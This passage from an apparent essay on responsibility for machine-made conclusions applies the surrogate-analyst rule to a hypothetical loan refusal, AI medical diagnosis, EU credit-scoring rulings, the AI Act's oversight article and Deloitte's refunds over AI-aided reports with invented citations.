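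The surveys compared one kind of adviser with another, so they don't show whether a judge who follows bad advice gets less blame if it came from a machine. Douer and Meyer's experiments with students provide some indirect evidence. The students' ratings of their own responsibility depended more on how capable they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed, and they rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves. If the public judges in the same way, a reviewer who approves a bad recommendation from a highly regarded system will get less blame than one who approves the same recommendation from a poorly regarded one, even if neither checked it.

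## Applying the surrogate-analyst rule outside criminal trials

Reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes and may get little blame for missing them, so holding the signer responsible is a weak safeguard by itself. An organisation could instead follow the surrogate-analyst cases and refuse to act on a conclusion unless somebody can answer for the work behind it. The Confrontation Clause does not require this of a bank, a hospital or a consultancy, so the argument for doing it has to be more general.

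### The general argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who presents a conclusion as true vouches for it.
2. The people it affects need to be able to test the work behind it.
3. Questioning someone who did not do the work cannot test it.
4. The relayer must therefore make the producer available, do the work again or leave the conclusion out.

People can limit what they vouch for. A property manager who tells a tenant that a cracked wall is safe has vouched for its safety, unless she adds that she is only repeating a software rating she can't check.

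How much people need to test a conclusion depends on how it affects them. The tenant can't ignore the wall the way someone can ignore a bad film recommendation. In criminal trials, the Constitution gives every defendant the right to confront witnesses, however small the charge. Elsewhere, somebody has to decide which conclusions matter enough to need testing.

The premise about questioning is too strong. A relayer can often explain a general method, and anyone can recheck a sum or a computer-checked proof. Questioning the relayer fails only for facts that the producer alone knew, such as whether A cleaned the instrument. The conclusion also leaves out the option of testing a machine's work through logs, repeat runs and validation studies, which is sometimes possible even if nobody can explain the work. The corrected argument still rules out the common practice of presenting a conclusion as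 true while offering no way to test it.

### A refused loan

Suppose Lena, a self-employed plumber, asks her bank for a €15,000 loan to buy a van. The bank gets her score, 41 out of 100, from a credit-scoring company's model. The bank refuses almost everyone who scores below 50. Tom, a loan officer, tells her that she is too likely to miss repayments.

Tom has vouched for a prediction about Lena. He could have told her only what he knew, that she scored 41 and that the bank's cut-off is 50. The bank would then have owed her an answer from whoever chose the cut-off and whoever produced the score.

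Lena has a good claim to test the prediction, because she may lose work without a van and the score depends on records about her that could be wrong. Suppose the scoring company has put another woman's unpaid debt on Lena's file because the two women share a name. Lena would spot the mistake at once if she saw the file.

Tom can check that he entered her income correctly, but he can't help her find the mistake because the company sent the bank only a score, with no list of debts. He knows even less about the score than B knew about the powder, since B had A's report.

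The bank has three ways to comply with the rule:

- **Make the producer available.** The scoring company provides a person who can tell Lena which records went into the score, correct them and run the model again. This would reveal the other woman's debt.
- **Do the work again.** Another officer, who has not seen the score, reads Lena's accounts. She earns €2,600 a month after tax and spends €1,900, which leaves €700 for a repayment of about €300. The officer can defend a decision based on these figures, and Lena can correct them.
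- **Leave the score out.** The bank decides as though the model had never rated her.

Excluding a conclusion has a different effect in a bank than in a criminal court. The prosecution has to prove its case, so a defendant usually benefits when the judge excludes its evidence. Lena does not benefit if the bank ignores her score and then refuses her for lack of information. An office that copies the rule therefore has to decide in advance what it will do when it excludes a conclusion. The bank could promise to judge Lena on her accounts alone. A hospital would need a different default, such as ordering another scan, because ignoring an AI system's unexplained warning of cancer could be more dangerous than acting on it.

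### A machine cannot take the stand

The most obvious objection is that the rule is impossible to follow. Rast could have testified in court, but the bank cannot call a model as a witness. If the producer must be present, the rule bans all machine conclusions, including good ones.

The best reply is that several people could tell Lena what she would want to learn from the producer. A clerk at the scoring company can show her the records. The model's developers can say how often applicants with similar scores missed repayments. The bank's credit manager can explain why the cut-off is 50 and not 40. Somebody could also run the model without the disputed debt to see whether the score rises. Together, these people and tests could catch more errors than one human analyst who no longer remembered the case.

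The developers may still be unable to explain why the model gave these particular records a score of 41. They can point to the weights in a simple formula, but for a large trained model they may only have experiments in which they change one input at a time. A bank could reasonably accept such experiments for a small loan if the model had been accurate for similar applicants. But if the company will not show the records, publish an error rate or rerun the score, the difficulty of explaining a model does not excuse it, because its refusal has little to do with the nature of machines.

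### Offices have no judge

The rule works in court partly because other people enforce it. A defence lawyer looks for weaknesses, a judge rules on the objection, and the jury never hears the excluded testimony. Lena has no lawyer, Tom's manager wants to keep costs down, and whoever would have to disregard the score has probably already seen it.

A Canadian case shows that public oversight may not fill the gap. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) covers a $1.6 million report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the government. The watchdog concluded that it had no power to investigate the firm's use of AI. The government had paid for the work and should have been its most demanding critic, but internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to a newspaper's investigation of the report.

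An office can recreate some of what a court provides. It can hide the score from the officer who reviews a refusal until she has recorded her own view. In Yan's experiment, this sequence helped trainee teachers resist misleading advice. The office can also let applicants complain to someone outside the lending department, or to an ombudsman who can order the bank to decide again. A client who buys a report can refuse to pay until the people who wrote it have explained its most important parts.

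Even a crude check can be effective. If a tenth of the citations in a long report are invented, a client who looks up 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the invented ones. The client doesn't need to know any law or statistics, and only has to decide beforehand to send the whole report back if any source is invented.

These measures still depend on organisations that may prefer not to know whether a machine's conclusion is sound. A bank that profits from fast refusals has little reason to set up a demanding review, and a department that has already announced a policy may not want to question the report behind it. This objection is a good argument against leaving the rule to voluntary codes, but a weaker one against a legal duty that the affected person or a regulator can enforce.

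### The cost of doing the work again

Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people a year based on their scores, and a one-hour independent review costs €60. Reviewing every refusal would cost €600,000. Much of that money would be spent on reviewing applicants who plainly could not afford the loan, and the bank would probably recover the cost by charging other borrowers more.

The bank doesn't have to review every refusal. Under notice-and-demand statutes, prosecutors have to call an analyst only if the defendant asks to question them, and the bank could likewise tell every refused applicant how to ask for a review. If 5% ask, the 500 reviews would cost €30,000, or €3 per refusal.

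A system that waits for complaints will miss people who don't suspect a mistake or don't feel able to argue with a bank. To estimate how many it misses, the bank could also review 200 randomly chosen refusals, for €12,000. If ten were wrong, it could estimate that about 500 of the year's refusals were, though with a sample that small the true number might easily be half or nearly twice that.

For very small decisions, even a review on request may cost too much. A €60 review would use up half a year's payments on a €10-a-month phone contract. In that case, the company can stop presenting the score as a finding about the customer and say only that it uses an automated filter which is sometimes wrong. It should also let her offer something else, such as a deposit. But the harm can be greater than the value of one contract suggests, because a scoring company may sell the same mistaken score to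 a landlord and a bank. The scoring company should then pay to correct the record, since it can correct it for everyone at once.

### When the machine is more accurate

Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis poses the hardest problem for the rule. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates language models to diagnose patients in stages. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, describes a study in *Science* that compared the system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

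| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

An earlier Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), was less fair to doctors. It turned 304 of the journal's published cases into exercises in which another language model gave out the patient's details only on request. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of the cases correctly and 21 generalists diagnosed 19.9%, but the doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. In the 2026 study, physicians had reference materials for the hard cases, so the system's large lead there is much better evidence that it is good at this kind of task.

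If the rates for typical emergencies held in a real hospital, MAI-DxO would diagnose 800 of 1,000 patients correctly and the physicians would diagnose 470. A rule that made doctors repeat the diagnosis and use their own answers would therefore give 330 more patients a wrong diagnosis. Most of those patients would probably prefer treatment for the right disease to having somebody they could question about the wrong diagnosis.

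The rule's defenders should concede that human work deserves no automatic priority. They can reply that a doctor can answer for a diagnosis she did not find herself. Suppose MAI-DxO suggests a rare adrenal tumour that she would never have thought of. She can order a hormone test and a scan, check whether the results fit, and explain them to the patient. Her answer then rests on evidence she understands, even if she does not know how the system arrived at its suggestion. This meets Mirończuk's standard of authorial warrant.

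This kind of checking also matters because the system was wrong in a fifth of the typical emergency cases. A doctor who orders a confirming test may discover that the system is wrong about her patient. But if she overrules it only because her first impression was different, she will often make things worse, as the physicians did when they rejected many of CORA's correct answers.

When no test can settle the matter in time, the doctor should tell the patient how often the system has been right in similar cases and admit that they cannot confirm its answer in this one. The doctor avoids responsibility laundering by doing this, and the patient can decide whether to accept treatment on those terms.

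The accuracy argument is weaker for Lena's loan. A hospital can often find out later what a patient had, but a bank that refuses Lena never learns whether she would have repaid. The bank can count how many high-scoring borrowers missed payments, but it has very little data on the people it turned away. A lender that wants to justify unexplained refusals by claiming superior accuracy would have to test that claim by lending to some low-scoring applicants.

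### SCHUFA and the score that decides

European law already applies something like the surrogate rule to credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

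A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it held and how it had calculated OQ's score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against the agency, so OQ went to court.

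The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. The ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

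The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, OQ could not use the rules on automated decisions to demand an explanation from SCHUFA. OQ could ask the lender, but lenders generally don't have the information. This is the surrogate problem again, since OQ can only question a lender that cannot explain the result, while SCHUFA, which can, denies having decided anything. The Court solved it by making the producer answerable.

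The CJEU's reasoning resembles Kagan's in *Smith v. Arizona*. Both examined how far a supposedly independent judgment depended on another source. Longoni's so-called "independent opinion" depended on Rast, and the lender's decision depended on the score.

"Draws strongly" is a vaguer test than Kagan's, however. It clearly covers Lena's bank, which refuses almost everyone who scores below 50, but it might not cover a bank that rejects 70% of low-scoring applicants after an officer reads their accounts. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another. The scoring company may not know how each customer uses its scores, but it can ask, or limit their use by contract.

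A bank might also try to escape the test by having Tom click "confirm" on every refusal. This should not work if a court looks at what actually happens, since a reviewer's almost constant agreement is strong evidence that the bank draws strongly on the score. But a careful reviewer may also agree most of the time, so a court would need to know whether the reviewer looked at anything besides the score.

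### What the explanation must contain

A right to an explanation is of little use if the company can answer with a mathematical formula. The CJEU addressed this in a February 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer known as CK because of an automated credit assessment. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary by a Swiss centre for banking law, puts the contract's payments at just €10 a month.

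According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the automated decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result may be.

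The scoring company might tell Lena that her score would have been 58 without the unpaid debt, and she could reply that the debt is not hers. If it told her that she would have scored 52 with three years of accounts instead of one, she would know how to improve her chances, but not whether new businesses really miss more repayments. To challenge that assumption, she would need evidence about other borrowers, which her own file does not contain.

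Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. New Jersey's courts reached a similar compromise in *State v. Pickett*, where the defence could inspect the source code under a protective order. Under the European approach, the customer may see none of the disputed information, so a judge or official would have to spot any mistake without help from the person who knows the facts best.

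Companies that break these rules risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and people who suffer damage can claim compensation. Neither remedy lets Lena ask follow-up questions, as cross-examination lets a defendant do. A written explanation can be accurate and still omit something she would have asked about.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, takes a different approach. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

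- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police, migration and border work. This is the closest Article 14 comes to requiring someone to redo the work.

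The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect financial fraud, so Tom's bank would have to appoint a competent overseer. The overseer could reverse Lena's refusal, but Article 14 does not require him to examine her accounts, talk to her or be able to explain the score. Unlike the surrogate rule, Article 14 gives no power to the person affected by the decision. Article 86 partly makes up for this by giving that person, for certain decisions, a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

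Article 14 may also rely too heavily on overseers' awareness of automation bias, since training in AI did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from planted errors. An overseer who knows about the bias but has two minutes for each application is unlikely to do better. The bank could comply more convincingly by giving him time, the applicant's documents and a record of how often his predecessors were right to overrule the system.

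Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives December 2, 2027 as the new starting date for the category that includes credit scoring. After that, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Lena's rights under the GDPR already apply.

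### Deloitte's partial refund

A contract can also make a supplier answer for its work, as Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) found in 2025. In December 2024, it had hired Deloitte to review independently whether the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025.

In August a journalist told the department that an academic had found numerous errors in Deloitte's report, according to emails in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) also credits an outside researcher with finding them. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and cited it in support of design principles, although the journalist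 had described the article as arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. CFO Dive adds that the report contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later disclosed that its staff had also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, wrote back that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never said that AI had caused them.

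Rishniw asked Deloitte to correct that statement, explain how it had checked the citations and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. She sought the repayment because the instalment was meant to pay for a report that met professional standards, and because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was roughly 22% of the contract's value of about A$440,000. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

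Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, because false footnotes would not change the results of testing computer code. But the assurance came from what Deloitte called an "Independent Review", which its own chief risk officer directed. The review resembles Longoni's "independent opinion", except that Deloitte's reviewers could question the colleagues who had done the work. The department could have asked another firm to test a few of the findings, which would have been much better evidence than a second assurance from Deloitte.

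The refund did not stop similar errors. In October 2026 the state of Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund on a study of merging three universities, which cost A$166,000. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes invented references and, citing Guardian Australia, two costs that came to A$659 million but appeared in the report as A$399 million. This time Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread, but readers could not tell from the disclosure which claims a person had checked.

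Planned clauses in Australian federal contracts will keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI, according to the Oberon Review, a local newspaper. The law firm Mallesons describes model clauses that make suppliers record how they use AI and hand over the records on request. Those duties last only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the service, unless the agency negotiates a longer period. In the DEWR case, the journalist's questions arrived seven weeks after the date on the final report, when such a duty might already have ended.

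A government can also threaten a supplier's future business, which may matter more to a large firm than one refund. In December 2025 Australian officials were reviewing whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

### Who can demand an answer

Each of these arrangements copies part of the surrogate-analyst rule:

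| Arrangement | Identifying the producer | Access to the work | Consequence | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate-analyst cases | The absent analyst | Questioning under oath | The court excludes the testimony | Any force outside criminal trials |
| GDPR rulings on credit scores | The scoring company | A written explanation, subject to trade secrets | Fines and compensation | A person whom the applicant can question |
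| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's provider | Tools for the overseer to interpret the output | Fines, from December 2027 | Access for the person affected |
| Deloitte's contract with DEWR | The firm | Whatever the client asks for and the contract allows | A partial refund | Rights for anyone except the client |

The last gap matters a great deal in the Deloitte case. Welfare recipients had the most at stake, because they could lose payments if the system was faulty, but they had no contract with Deloitte. When the firm sent its corrected report for publication, it also sent the department copies showing the revisions, in an email headed "Not for distribution". A welfare recipient who wanted to know what had changed would have had to compare the two published versions line by line.

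Lena is better off in this respect because she can make her own demand under the GDPR. But to do that, she has to know that a score decided her case and which company produced it, and Tom told her only that she was too likely to miss repayments.
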